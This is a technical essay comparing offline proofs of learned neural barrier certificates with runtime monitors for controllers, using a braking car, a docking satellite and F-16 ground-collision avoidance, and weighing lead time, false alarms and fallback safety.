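The guarantee from a passed check expires. Each new pass extends it by one interval, but nothing ensures that the next check will pass. An offline proof of the same conditions has no such time limit. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) makes the same point about a related method that simulates several candidate controllers over a fixed period. Staying within the constraints for that period does not by itself establish safety for all future time. An exception is a machine that can reach a state where it stays safe, as the car does if it stops before the wall and remains there.

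The guarantee from the algorithm for ReLU barriers also differs slightly from the theorem's. When the cone contains no unsafe state, the monitor reports a pass without examining the barrier, so the car at 90 metres would pass even with a wrong barrier. The pass is still useful because it proves that the car cannot hit the wall within 4.2 seconds, whatever the policy does, but it does not prove that the barrier conditions hold in the cone.

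The policy's role in step 3 is less clear. Henzinger and colleagues define a condition that uses the input the policy would choose, but their monitor has no access to the policy, only to the limits on the input. SEEV checks only whether some permitted input keeps B from falling, and the car example above uses that version.

Under SEEV's version, a car whose policy keeps coasting from 80 metres leaves the claimed safe region at 60 metres, even though every check up to that point has passed. The engineer would need to add a filter to the policy, or at least a simple alarm that goes off when B is negative.

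The monitor could instead require the condition to hold for every permitted input. But coasting always makes B fall while the car is moving, so even a valid barrier would fail this stricter check at almost every boundary state. In the satellite test below, the monitor raised no alarms on two valid barriers, which suggests that it did not use the stricter check.

### Why an alarm may be harmless

The cone contains many states the machine will never visit, and a violation at any of them can trigger an alarm. The algorithm also checks whole linear pieces, including parts outside the cone.

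For example, suppose the network has learned the barrier

B = d − v − 2 max(0, v − 10)

At 80 metres and 20 m/s, the cone reaches the wall as before. The search finds the boundary at 40 metres, where full braking gives B' = 15 − v = −5, so the check fails and the monitor raises an alarm. But if the policy brakes fully from 80 metres, the car stops 40 metres short of the wall. B never drops below 37.5 on the way, so the car does not come near the boundary.

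The car could have stopped even from the state that failed the check, since it needs exactly 40 metres at 20 m/s. Up to that speed, this barrier labels a state safe only if the car has room to stop. The barrier is flawed because a braking car can leave the claimed safe region before it stops. The alarm correctly indicates this flaw, but the car is in no danger if it brakes in time.

### The satellite docking test

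Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another in Earth orbit. Its state has six variables, three for relative position and three for relative velocity, and the controller sets the thrust along each axis every 0.1 seconds. The satellite must stay within a region that corresponds to its line of sight to the target. The monitor predicted the set of reachable states by moving it forward in fixed steps, using the known limits on thrust.

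They first ran SEEV on four barrier networks:

| Network (layers × units) | SEEV result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8 | Valid | 50.21 s |
| 4 × 8 | Valid | 253.20 s |
| 8 × 16 | Timeout | over 2 hours |
| 16 × 16 | Invalid | 6.03 s |

SEEV finished fastest on the largest network because it can stop at the first counterexample. The two proofs took four to five times as long as those Zhang and colleagues reported for spacecraft networks of the same shapes. The networks came from separate training runs, and the problem setup and computer may also have differed, so times for the same shape can vary considerably.

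The monitor then checked 323 simulated runs from random starting states, with lookaheads of 40 to 200 steps, or 4 to 20 seconds. If the two extra intervals in the theorem are subtracted from this lookahead, 200 steps provide 19.8 seconds of advance assurance.

On the two valid networks, the monitor passed all 323 runs at every lookahead. The next table shows the results for the other two.

| Lookahead (steps) | Passed, either network | Flagged, 8 × 16 (timeout) | Flagged, 16 × 16 (invalid) | Unaccounted for, 8 × 16 |
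|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 318 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 80 | 292 | 26 | 31 | 5 |
| 120 | 255 | 63 | 68 | 5 |
| 160 | 199 | 113 | 124 | 11 |
| 200 | 142 | 164 | 181 | 17 |

The result for the 8 × 16 network is the most interesting because SEEV had found neither a proof nor a counterexample in two hours. If the monitor checks each linear piece exactly, a failed check means the piece contains a real violation and the barrier is invalid. Henzinger and colleagues describe these alarms as detected violations, but they don't list the violating states, so others cannot easily confirm the violations.

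For the 8 × 16 network, the passed and flagged runs add up to 323 only at 40 steps. At 200 steps they add up to 306, and the paper does not explain the missing 17. The text reports no violations at lookaheads below about 70 steps, although the results include five flagged runs at 40. That sentence may refer only to the runs plotted beside it.

### The barrier or the unsafe set?

The number of passed runs is the same for both failing networks at all five lookaheads. The two networks have different sizes and weights, so the outcome probably doesn't depend much on the details of each network.

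Step 1 of the algorithm probably explains this. Whether the cone meets the unsafe set depends on the starting state, the path, the dynamics, the thrust limits and the lookahead, but not directly on the barrier. If both networks were tested on the same runs, the 142 passes at 200 steps may be the runs whose cones never reached an unsafe state. In all the others, the monitor would then have checked the barrier and found a failure.

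The computing times also make sense if the monitor rarely had to examine the 16 × 16 network in the runs that passed. At 200 steps, it took an average of 4.39 ms per step in those runs, even though the network has 256 units. It took 8.21 ms for the valid 4 × 8 network, which has only 32 units.

On the two failing networks, a monitor without any barrier might therefore have passed the same runs. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, had already built such a monitor for 1/10-scale racing cars. The monitor predicts the region the car could reach under its current control action, and switches to a safety controller if that region touches an obstacle or another car's predicted region. They ran it on embedded hardware with several kinds of controller, including learned ones, without analysing the controllers.

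A valid barrier does seem to prevent some alarms. If the runs were the same for all four networks, the cone reached the unsafe set in 181 runs at 200 steps. A monitor that used only the cone would have flagged all 181, whereas the barrier check cleared all of them for the two valid networks. In the car example, the valid barrier likewise prevents an alarm at 80 metres, twice the car's stopping distance.

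The number of flagged runs rose from 5 to 164 with a longer lookahead, which reaches the unsafe set from more starting states and so makes the monitor examine the barrier more often. The rise does not mean that 164 satellites were in danger. Henzinger and colleagues do not report how many flagged runs later became unsafe, so readers cannot tell from the results how often alarms were needless or how many accidents a fallback would have prevented.

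### Lookahead and computing time

Henzinger and colleagues report an average of less than 16 ms per step for lookaheads of up to 200 steps, compared with a control interval of 100 ms. The averages for individual groups of runs are lower:

| Network and runs | 40 steps | 120 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8, all runs | 2.52 ms | 3.27 ms | 4.06 ms |
| 4 × 8, all runs | 2.72 ms | 4.90 ms | 8.21 ms |
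| 8 × 16, passed | 2.76 ms | 3.35 ms | 4.01 ms |
| 8 × 16, flagged | 6.18 ms | 5.18 ms | 7.84 ms |
| 16 × 16, passed | 3.09 ms | 3.70 ms | 4.39 ms |
| 16 × 16, flagged | 6.49 ms | 6.47 ms | 8.93 ms |

The cone grows much faster than these times. If thrust is limited and the weaker orbital forces are ignored, the range of possible velocities grows in proportion to the lookahead, and the range of positions in proportion to its square. With three axes, the volume of a box around the reachable states therefore grows with the ninth power of the lookahead. A lookahead five times as long gives a box with nearly two million times the volume, unless the box first reaches the edge of the state space. Covering it with a fixed grid would be impractical, but the monitor needs only one check for each linear piece, however much of the piece lies in the cone.

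The theorem's deadline applies to every check, so the averages still do not establish that the monitor meets it. An average of 8.21 ms would be possible even if 8% of the checks took the full 100 ms. Checks are also most likely to be late when the machine is near the edge of the claimed safe region, where a delay is most dangerous. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor may have to check many pieces there, and that the fallback may then be too late.

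Jäger and colleagues use a monitor to decide when a small path-following robot should switch to a trusted controller. The monitor took 0.028 ms on average but 4.13 ms at worst, almost 150 times as long. The ratio may be different for the satellite, because Jäger and colleagues compute most of the safe region at design time, which leaves less to compute while the robot moves. They chose that design partly because it is hard to guarantee that a full reachability calculation will finish on time on a small embedded processor.

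Jäger and colleagues describe earlier systems that return to a stored safe sequence of commands if a proof does not finish in time. The lookahead monitor could likewise treat a missed deadline as a failed check, which would protect the guarantee but cause an alarm whenever a computation ran late.

### What the model leaves out

The satellite's equations are linear, so a linear program is enough to check each piece, as in SEEV's own spacecraft test. Henzinger and colleagues expect the framework to work for nonlinear machines if suitable prediction and verification methods are available, but they tested only the satellite. The few-millisecond times may not hold for an aircraft or a car on a curved road.

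The monitor can also pass a dangerous state if the model is wrong. Suppose the road is icy and the brakes give only 2 m/s². The cone still contains the car's real path, because the monitor allows for any braking from 0 to 5 m/s². But the barrier check assumes that 5 m/s² is available. At 60 metres and 20 m/s, the valid one-unit barrier gives B' = 0 with braking at 5 m/s², while the true value on ice is −12. The monitor would therefore raise no alarm at 80 metres, although the car needs 100 metres to stop.

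A downhill road causes a different error. If the car can speed up by itself, it may reach states outside the cone, so even a pass without a barrier check is no longer reliable. The engineer can widen the input range to include the slope, but this makes the cone larger and causes more alarms.

### Work published in 2026

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu had planned to extend their monitor to machines with random behaviour. In October 2026, they and two other researchers published a method for such machines in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026), but it does not look ahead. It collects statistical evidence from observed states, much as the method of Cao and colleagues does. It covers barriers and other functions that have to decrease on average, such as those that prove a robot will eventually reach its target. It needs certain bounds for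 scaling the evidence, but no model of how the real machine moves.

The main addition is a way to choose bets by location. In one example, a robot moves towards its target in small steps and slips backwards a quarter of the time, which its certificate allows. It slips more often on a hill partway along the route. A monitor that gives all past steps equal weight dilutes the evidence from the hill with that from the flat ground. The new monitor gives more weight to steps that began near the current position, so it can bet heavily on the hill and little elsewhere.

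In a test on a building's heating system, where the building lost 8% more heat than expected, the certificate's condition failed at about a quarter of the observations. The location-based monitor raised an alarm in all 50 runs, while the monitor with equal weights raised none. Another evaluation covered 48 test settings with learned controllers and certificates under changed dynamics. When the location-based monitor tested only that the certificate did not rise on average, it raised alarms in 43.1% of runs, compared with about 11% for the others.

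Even so, the median delay in the heating test was 3,043 observations. In another test, Giacobbe and colleagues reduced a controller's input by 5%, which violated the condition at every step. Each monitor detected this in fewer than half of the runs. The lookahead monitor can raise an alarm before the machine reaches a violation, but it needs a model. For a machine with substantial random disturbances, the monitor's cone would have to include all of them, however unlikely.

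Local calculations can also repair a barrier during operation. In *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026) start from an approximate barrier, which may be a trained network, and lower its value wherever even the best input cannot keep it from falling. Each update subtracts the rate of fall multiplied by a small time step. In tests, ground vehicles and quadcopters adapted to new obstacles and to wind while moving.

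The car's faulty barrier, d − v²/12, shows how the repair works. At 35 metres and 20 m/s, its value is 1.67 and falls by 3.33 per second under full braking. An update with a time step of 0.1 seconds lowers the value to 1.33. Repeated updates over the whole region converge to d − v²/10, the exact barrier for brakes of 5 m/s², which gives this state a value of −5. The calculation uses a grid of states, and Tonkens and colleagues note that such methods typically handle fewer than six state variables. One of their two algorithms saves time by updating only the parts of the grid that need it, but the six-variable satellite would still be difficult.

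## Comparing the time each method takes to give a useful answer

On the satellite's 8 × 16 network, SEEV ran for two hours without a result, while the lookahead monitor took an average of 7.84 ms per step in the runs it flagged at its longest lookahead. The ratio of these times, about 900,000, means very little because SEEV spent the two hours on a single attempt to check every state, while 7.84 ms is the time for one of many checks, each covering only the next 20 seconds of one run.

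Comparing total computation is fairer. The monitor repeats its check every 0.1 seconds, so it uses two hours of computing time in about 25 hours of operation. SEEV's proof for the valid 4 × 8 network took 253 seconds. Assuming both programs ran on the same computer, the monitor uses that much computing time in 51 minutes of operation. The monitor also has to keep computing during every later run, which the proof already covers.

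Even total computation leaves out how long the machine runs before a fault shows up, and how much time remains to react. An engineer therefore needs to keep five times apart:

- *Time to a proof* is how long a verifier runs before it has proved the barrier conditions at every state in the region. How soon can we rely on the barrier everywhere in the model?
- *Time to an offline counterexample* is how long a search runs before it finds a state where a condition is false. How soon can we find out that this barrier is wrong?
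- *Computation per monitoring step* is how long the monitor takes to process one observation. Can it keep up with the machine?
- *Operating time until a violation is met* is how long the machine runs before the monitor has anything to detect. How long could a fault stay hidden?
- *Lead time* is the time between an alarm and the last moment at which the fallback can still prevent harm. Will the alarm come early enough?

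### Proofs and counterexamples before deployment

Finding a counterexample can take as long as proving a barrier valid. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested an exact method on 24 barrier networks, for systems with two to six state variables and no control input. The method proved 17 of the barriers valid, taking from 3.9 seconds to 5.5 hours each, and refuted the other seven, taking from 3.4 minutes to 8.6 hours each.

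Refuting an invalid network was slow because the algorithm lists every piece of the boundary before it checks any. On the six-variable system, a valid network with two layers of 8 units took 348 seconds, and an invalid one with two layers of 12 took almost 90 times as long. An algorithm that checked each piece upon finding it could stop at the first violation, although the first violation might be in the last piece.

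Gradient search avoids listing the pieces. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes such searches as much faster than solving linear programs, but failing to find a violation doesn't prove that none exists. The paper also notes that bound propagation produces a candidate state without extra computation, at the point where the lower bound is lowest.

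The candidate may not be a real violation. For the car with the faulty barrier B = d − v²/12, the lowest bound in the box from 30 to 40 metres and 15 to 20 m/s is at 30 metres and 20 m/s. B is −3.33 there, so the state lies outside the claimed safe region and does not violate the rate condition. Checking this takes one evaluation of B.

Because gradient search is so quick, some researchers use it throughout training and run the verifier only at the end. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) does this for Lyapunov functions, which prove that a machine settles at a target state. Earlier methods repeatedly called a solver during training to find counterexamples. In this paper, counterexamples from gradient search were good enough to guide training, so the verifier only had to run once afterwards.

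Timeouts make average times misleading. SEEV finished on three of the four satellite networks in an average of 103 seconds, but that average excludes the fourth network, which timed out after two hours, and combines two proofs with one refutation. Listing each outcome with its own time is more informative.

### How many runs until a fault appears

If a monitor flags a share p of all runs, the first flag takes 1/p runs on average. With a lookahead of 4 seconds, Henzinger and colleagues flagged 5 of 323 satellite runs on the 8 × 16 network, so the first flag would take about 65 runs. With a lookahead of 20 seconds, they flagged 164 of the runs, so it would take about two runs.

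The wait can be much longer than the average. The chance of at least one flag in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a rate of 5 flags in 323 runs, the chance of seeing no flag in the first 65 runs is 36%, and it takes 192 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one. But that count is compatible with true rates from about 0.5% to 3.6%, which correspond to average waits of 200 and 28 runs.

If a fault occurs with a small probability p in each run, a monitor needs about 3/p runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs, that is about 30,000 runs. At one hour per run, this would take a single machine almost three and a half years of continuous operation, or a fleet of 100 about 12 days, regardless of how fast the monitor computes.

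When a random sample contains no failures, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate. The monitor flagged none of the 323 runs on the two valid satellite networks. Solving (1 − p)³²³ = 0.05 gives p = 0.92%, so from the runs alone an engineer could conclude with 95% confidence that the monitor would flag fewer than about 0.9% of runs. A fault that appears once in 10,000 runs would probably go undetected, since 323 runs have only about a 3% chance of revealing it. SEEV's proofs for the same two networks rule out such a fault everywhere in the model.

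These numbers become very large for rare road accidents. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) applies the formula to fatal accidents per kilometre. Even with no fatalities, the test distance must be at least −ln(α)/p, where p is the tolerable rate and α is the accepted risk of a wrong conclusion. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses a target of 7.1 failures per billion miles and 95% confidence, then doubles the result as a safety factor, which gives about 844 million miles without a failure.

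### When the runs are not independent

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent and representative of later use. If the 323 runs came from 32 days, with about ten nearly identical runs on each day, they would provide little more information than 32 runs, and the upper bound would rise from 0.92% to almost 9%.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines how doubts about whether tests are independent affect reliability claims. In its road-testing example, if the prior doubts are strong enough, confidence in a failure bound falls to zero, however many tests the engineer adds.

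Test runs can be independent without being representative. If the car's driver brakes early in every test, the runs provide no information about a driver who brakes late. A change of weather, payload or software can also make old runs unrepresentative.

Earlier evidence can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose an engineer has good reason to believe there is a 90% chance that the machine has no fault and a 10% chance that it has one that appears once in 10,000 runs. After about 7,500 clean runs, the probability of the fault falls from 10% to 5%. Without the initial confidence, the engineer needed 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of detecting the fault if it existed. That is not quite the same claim, because the 5% is the probability that the fault exists.

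The 90% is hard to justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests counting how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. A new kind of learned barrier may have too few predecessors to support a figure like 90%. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) finds that, if no fatalities occur, prior evidence can substantially reduce the miles needed compared with a calculation by the research organisation RAND.

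### Lead time for the braking car

Suppose the car holds its speed until the alarm, and the fallback then brakes fully at 5 m/s². The monitor checks the current state against the faulty barrier d − v²/12. It raises an alarm when even full braking would violate the rate condition, which happens once d falls below v²/12 + v/6. The car needs v²/10 metres to stop. Subtracting this from the alarm distance and dividing by the speed gives the lead time in seconds:

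lead time = (10 − v)/60

| Speed (m/s) | Alarm distance (m) | Stopping distance (m) | Lead time, continuous checks (s) | Worst lead time, checks every 0.1 s (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.92 | 2.5 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 20 | 36.67 | 40 | −0.17 | −0.27 |

A negative lead time means the alarm comes after the last chance to stop. At 20 m/s, the car has to start braking 40 metres from the wall, but the monitor correctly reports the barrier violation only at 36.67 metres, so the car hits the wall at 5.8 m/s.

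Checking every 0.1 seconds makes this worse, because the car may cross the alarm distance just after a check. At 20 m/s, it can travel another 2 metres before the next check. Even at 5 m/s, the delay eliminates the small positive margin.

Lookahead gives a car travelling at 20 m/s just enough room to stop. If the monitor also checks the state the car would reach by holding its speed for another 0.27 seconds, the alarm comes about 40 to 42 metres from the wall, depending on when the monitor takes its observations.

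This figure excludes computing time and the brakes' response time. At constant speed, each delay adds its full duration to the lookahead. If the computation takes 16 ms and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act, the monitor needs a lookahead of about 0.48 seconds.

The figure of 0.27 seconds depends on knowing exactly how the barrier is wrong, and an engineer who knew that would correct the barrier. Henzinger and colleagues' rule gives 4.2 seconds of lookahead without that knowledge. A monitor that checked the rate condition at every state within that range would raise an alarm about 120 metres from the wall, three times the distance the car needs to stop. A driver who intended to start braking at 60 metres would consider that alarm unnecessary.

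The alarm distance also depends on which version of the rate condition the monitor checks. CertPM estimates how fast B is actually changing, so it would detect a violation at 53.3 metres because the car is not braking. That is 0.67 seconds before the last chance to stop, and at least 0.47 seconds would remain once CertPM had the observations it needs. But a car that keeps driving towards a wall at constant speed eventually violates this version of the condition even with a valid barrier. With the correct barrier, d − v²/10, the violation would begin at 60 metres. The alarm at 53.3 metres is therefore useful for stopping the car, but it is not evidence that the barrier is wrong.

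An error in the monitor's braking model can also delay the alarm. If the model used an incorrect deceleration of 6 m/s², the monitor would raise its alarm only at 33.3 metres, a third of a second too late even with continuous checks.

### Lead times in robot and truck tests

Researchers often measure the time from an alarm to the accident, which is longer than the lead time defined here because it includes the time the fallback needs to act. In the robot-arm test, Cao and colleagues counted the steps from an alarm until the arm left its workspace. At 20 steps per second, the median was 52 steps (2.6 seconds) with the impatient threshold they chose, 64 steps (3.2 seconds) with the constant threshold and 50.5 steps (about 2.5 seconds) with the patient one.

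The medians are not evidence that the constant threshold gave earlier warnings, because they include only runs in which an alarm came before the exit, and stricter thresholds missed more of the exits. Runs in which the arm left quickly, some within 35 to 39 steps, tend to drop out of the medians as the threshold rises. With the patient threshold, stopping at the alarm failed in 65 of the 83 dangerous runs, so counting the runs without a useful alarm as zero would make the median zero.

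A test with a commercial self-driving truck shows the tradeoff between early warnings and unnecessary ones. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) simulated a car cutting in front of the truck while errors distorted the truck's estimate of the car's position. They examined two common warning signs in 300 runs generated by a program trained to find failures.

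One warning sign was a time to collision below 1.5 seconds. It occurred in 19 runs, nine of which ended in a collision, and in those nine it came 2.24 seconds before impact on average. The other sign was that the truck would have to brake at more than 7 m/s² to avoid the collision, which it could not do. This occurred in only four runs, all of which ended in a collision, and came 0.23 seconds before impact on average. An alarm based on the required braking would therefore have raised no false alarms in these runs, but it would always have come too late for braking to help.

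### The five times for each method

The figures in the table come from different machines and problems, so they show typical scales but can't be used to rank the methods. The first row covers the exact and bound-based verifiers described earlier, as well as the method of Ren and colleagues.

| Method | Time to a proof | Time to an offline counterexample | Computation per monitoring step | Operating time until a violation is met | Lead time |
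|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline verifier | 0.4 s to 5.5 h, or a timeout | 6 s to 8.6 h, or a timeout | None | None | Not applicable, since the check happens before deployment |
| Offline search by gradients or guided simulation | Cannot prove validity | From one evaluation to hours of simulation | None | None | Not applicable |
| Monitor that checks the current state | Cannot prove validity | Only if used in simulation | A few evaluations of B | Until the machine reaches a violating state | −0.17 s for the car at 20 m/s, before delays |
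| Monitor that collects evidence | Cannot prove validity | Only if used in simulation | 0.43 ms for the robot arm | Until violations begin, plus up to hundreds or thousands of steps to collect evidence | Median of 2.6 s before the arm left its workspace, if an alarm came first |
| Lookahead monitor | Proves only the next few seconds | Only if used in simulation | 2.5 to 10.4 ms on average for the satellite | About 65 runs with 4 s of lookahead, or two with 20 s | Set by the lookahead, if every check finishes on time |

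### Where offline search finds faults sooner

An offline search can start in any state, including states the machine rarely reaches. For the car, about 1.9% of the claimed safe region violates the rate condition even under full braking. Random sampling would find one of these states after about 53 tries on average, which would take well under a second. A runtime monitor might never detect one if the driver always brakes early.

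Similarly, SEEV refuted the satellite's 16 × 16 network in six seconds, before any flight. With 4 seconds of lookahead, the monitor would have needed about 65 runs on average to raise its first alarm.

Offline search also has an advantage when each violation is small. A calculation at one state refuted the noisy oscillator's learned barrier, whereas Cao and colleagues' monitor needed about 300 steps, or 30 seconds of the oscillator's operation.

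Guided simulation can find failures that random simulation misses. Warner and colleagues ran the truck through 2,000 random simulations, which took 26 hours and produced no collisions. By the formula for clean runs, this shows only that the collision rate is probably below 0.15% under their assumed sensor errors. They then used adaptive stress testing, which trains a program to choose errors that cause a collision, and got collisions in 87.7% of 1,000 training runs in just under nine hours. Tuning the method took extra time, but its default settings had already produced collisions in 96% of 300 runs.

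Many of those collisions required very unlikely sensor errors. A second method, which trains a network to generate dangerous errors, found collisions in only about 3% of its 300 test runs, but with errors about as likely as those in the random simulations. Neither percentage estimates how often the truck would crash on the road, because both methods are designed to find collisions.

The advantage of guided methods shrinks when failures are common. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) compares random sampling of a program's inputs with a method that also uses a solver to settle whole regions of inputs at once. For an event with a probability of about 0.67%, the solver-based method needed about 520 samples to decide whether that probability was above or below a given limit. Random sampling was still inconclusive after 200,000 samples when the limit was within 0.05 percentage points of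 the true probability. For events with a probability above about 1%, random sampling was more efficient because the solver took more time than it saved.

An offline search of the model cannot find faults that exist only on the real machine, such as weak brakes on a wet road, so the runtime monitor keeps its advantage for those faults.

Engineers can also run a monitor in simulation before deployment and collect the violations it finds, as Henzinger and colleagues suggest. The simulation does not have to run in real time, so the wait for a violation again depends on computing speed. On the 8 × 16 network, where SEEV found nothing in two hours, the monitor with 20 seconds of lookahead would have flagged a violation after about two simulated runs.

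## When to rely on a monitor instead of a longer proof attempt

When a verifier times out, as SEEV did on the satellite's 8 × 16 network, the engineer can keep trying for a proof or deploy the machine with a monitor. Five questions help with this choice:

1. Is there a fallback that is safe from every state where an alarm may come?
2. Does the alarm leave the fallback enough time?
3. Is the model accurate enough for a proof to matter?
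4. How much do needless stops cost?
5. Would one hidden fault affect a whole fleet at once?

The order of the questions matters because an alarm cannot prevent an accident without a safe fallback and enough time to use it. If either is missing, the engineer needs a proof, a better fallback or a narrower range of operation, whatever the answers to the other questions are.

### A safe fallback

For a warehouse robot, the fallback is to stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes fallbacks for machines that can stop and for those that cannot. A ground vehicle can stop in a safe place and stay there. An aeroplane has to keep moving, so its fallback may be to circle in airspace clear of obstacles.

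Stopping is often a poor fallback for a docking satellite. In the orbital model that Hobbs and colleagues use, a satellite can rest near its target without thrust only if it is directly ahead of or behind it on the same orbit. If it stops 100 metres above the target, it will be about 3.8 km behind after one 102-minute orbit. A better fallback is to coast around the target on an ellipse, which uses no fuel. But getting onto the ellipse takes fuel, so this fallback is unavailable when the tank is nearly empty. It is also unsafe once the two satellites touch, because a sudden burn could damage both.

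Aircraft have similar exceptions. When a US Air Force F-16 is about to hit the ground, its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The system's requirements forbid this manoeuvre during landing, during aerial refuelling and when the aircraft is too slow.

ASTM's industry standard F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), gives designers a way to calculate when they can rely on a monitor. The designer works out the states where the monitor can detect misbehaviour and the states where the fallback can keep the aircraft safe. The overlap is the system's *coverage*, and the designer must ensure that the system operates only there. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, a paper about the standard's revision, recommend filling gaps in coverage with another monitor or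 fallback, or forbidding operation in those states.

### Enough lead time

At 20 m/s, the monitor's alarm for the car with the faulty barrier came 0.17 seconds after the last chance to stop. ASTM requires designers to quantify every delay from sensor input to the end of recovery.

A warehouse robot usually has more than enough time to stop. At 1.5 m/s, with a braking deceleration of 1 m/s² and a total delay of 0.3 seconds, it stops within 1.6 metres, so a sensor with a forward range of five metres is enough.

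How much warning the satellite needs to stop depends on its speed. In one simulation, Hobbs and colleagues give a 50-kilogram satellite a maximum thrust of 0.5 newtons, so it can decelerate at only 0.01 m/s². If we ignore the weaker orbital forces, stopping from 0.1 m/s takes 10 seconds and half a metre, while stopping from 1 m/s takes 100 seconds and 50 metres. The 20-second lookahead that Henzinger and colleagues tested would be long enough for the slow approach but much too short for the fast one.

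An aircraft may have almost no time to recover. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds, while the instructor called three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the jet up when it was less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At that average rate of descent, it would have lost at least 900 feet with each further second.

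If the lead time is too short, lowering the system's speed often helps more than using a faster monitor, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

### A model accurate enough for a proof to matter

A proof applies only to the machine as modelled. The equations of motion for a satellite in orbit are well understood, so a proof about it is very useful if its mass and thrust are known. A warehouse robot's braking depends on its load, its tyres and the dust on the floor. If the engineer can't bound these, a monitor that uses measured states is more useful than a longer proof attempt.

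Like proofs, many monitors depend on a model, and any alarm relies on assumptions about what the fallback can do. For example, if a vehicle's brakes are weaker than expected, both the proof and the fallback may fail, so the brakes should be measured before using either method.

The controller must also account for sensor errors. Abate and colleagues give it a box of states that is certain to contain the true state, and require an input that is safe for every state in the box. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and its distance sensor, which may be wrong by up to two metres, reads 42 metres. The controller must assume the distance is only 40 metres and brake fully at once.

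### The cost of needless stops

An invented example shows how the numbers interact. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 missions would end unsafely without a monitor. The monitor catches 80% of these in time, and the fallback works in 95% of the cases it catches:

10 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 7.6 accidents prevented

Of the remaining 2.4 accidents, the monitor misses 2 and the fallback fails in 0.4. The monitor also raises false alarms at a rate of 5% per mission. In the 9,990 missions that would have ended safely, it causes about 500 needless stops, or 66 for each accident prevented. Only about one alarm in 63 comes from a mission in real danger.

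The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Unsafe missions left | Needless stops | Needless stops per accident prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 500 | 66 |
| Monitor catches 20% in time | 8.1 | 500 | 263 |
| Monitor catches 95% in time | 1.0 | 500 | 55 |
| Fallback works in 50% of cases | 6.0 | 500 | 125 |
| False-alarm rate of 0.1% | 2.4 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 100 missions would end unsafely | 24 | 495 | 6.5 |
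| 1 mission would end unsafely | 0.24 | 500 | 658 |

Whether preventing one accident justifies 66 needless stops depends on the machine. If a stop costs a warehouse $5 in lost work and a collision costs $5,000, the monitor prevents $38,000 in collision losses for $2,500 in stops. If a collision only dents a $200 box, the monitor prevents $1,520 in losses, which is less than the stops cost.

For the satellite, one collision could destroy two spacecraft, so 66 abandoned approaches may be acceptable. But if the satellite carries enough fuel for only two attempts, and false alarms on the two are independent, both attempts would have false alarms in 0.25% of missions. About 25 of the 10,000 missions would then fail because of false alarms, compared with 7.6 collisions prevented.

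The right decision may be the opposite for the aircraft, because its fallback may itself be dangerous. Suppose the fallback is an emergency landing that goes wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the alarm was justified. The 500 needless landings would then cause 25 accidents, and adding the monitor would raise the total from 10 to more than 27. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 1.5% before the monitor prevented more accidents than it caused. The warehouse robot doesn't have this problem, because if it fails to stop after a needless alarm, it keeps working.

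People may also respond to false alarms by switching the monitor off. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot expected a single needless pull-up to make pilots switch Auto GCAS off. If operators switched the monitor off in half of the missions in the example, it would prevent only 3.8 accidents. The developers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". They also had test pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when the dive no longer felt comfortable. Based on these tests, they decided not to count a manoeuvre as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Lift doors are the opposite case, because missing a person in the doorway is much worse than reopening the doors for nothing.

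Lowering a monitor's false-alarm rate usually makes it miss more faults. For a long series of missions, Cao and colleagues suggest halving the permitted false-alarm probability with each mission, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% however long the series continues. But the evidence score needed to raise an alarm then doubles with each mission, from 40 in the first to 20,480 in the tenth, so the monitor soon becomes much less sensitive.

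The engineer should compare these results with what a longer proof attempt could achieve. Suppose that faults in the barrier cause 9 of the 10 unsafe missions and a wrong model causes the other. An attempt that ends with a proved barrier, after retraining if necessary, prevents 9 accidents and causes no needless stops. But if the chance of success is 50%, the attempt prevents 4.5 accidents on average, fewer than the monitor's 7.6. The attempt is the better choice when its chance of success exceeds 84%. If barrier faults cause only 5 of the 10 unsafe missions, the monitor prevents more accidents even when the proof is certain to succeed.

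The choice also depends on how much risk is acceptable. If the limit is one unsafe mission in 10,000, the monitor in the example is not good enough, since it leaves 2.4 per 10,000. Even a perfect fallback would leave the 2 that the monitor misses. Using the proved barrier and the monitor together would reduce the number to 0.24.

### Faults that a whole fleet shares

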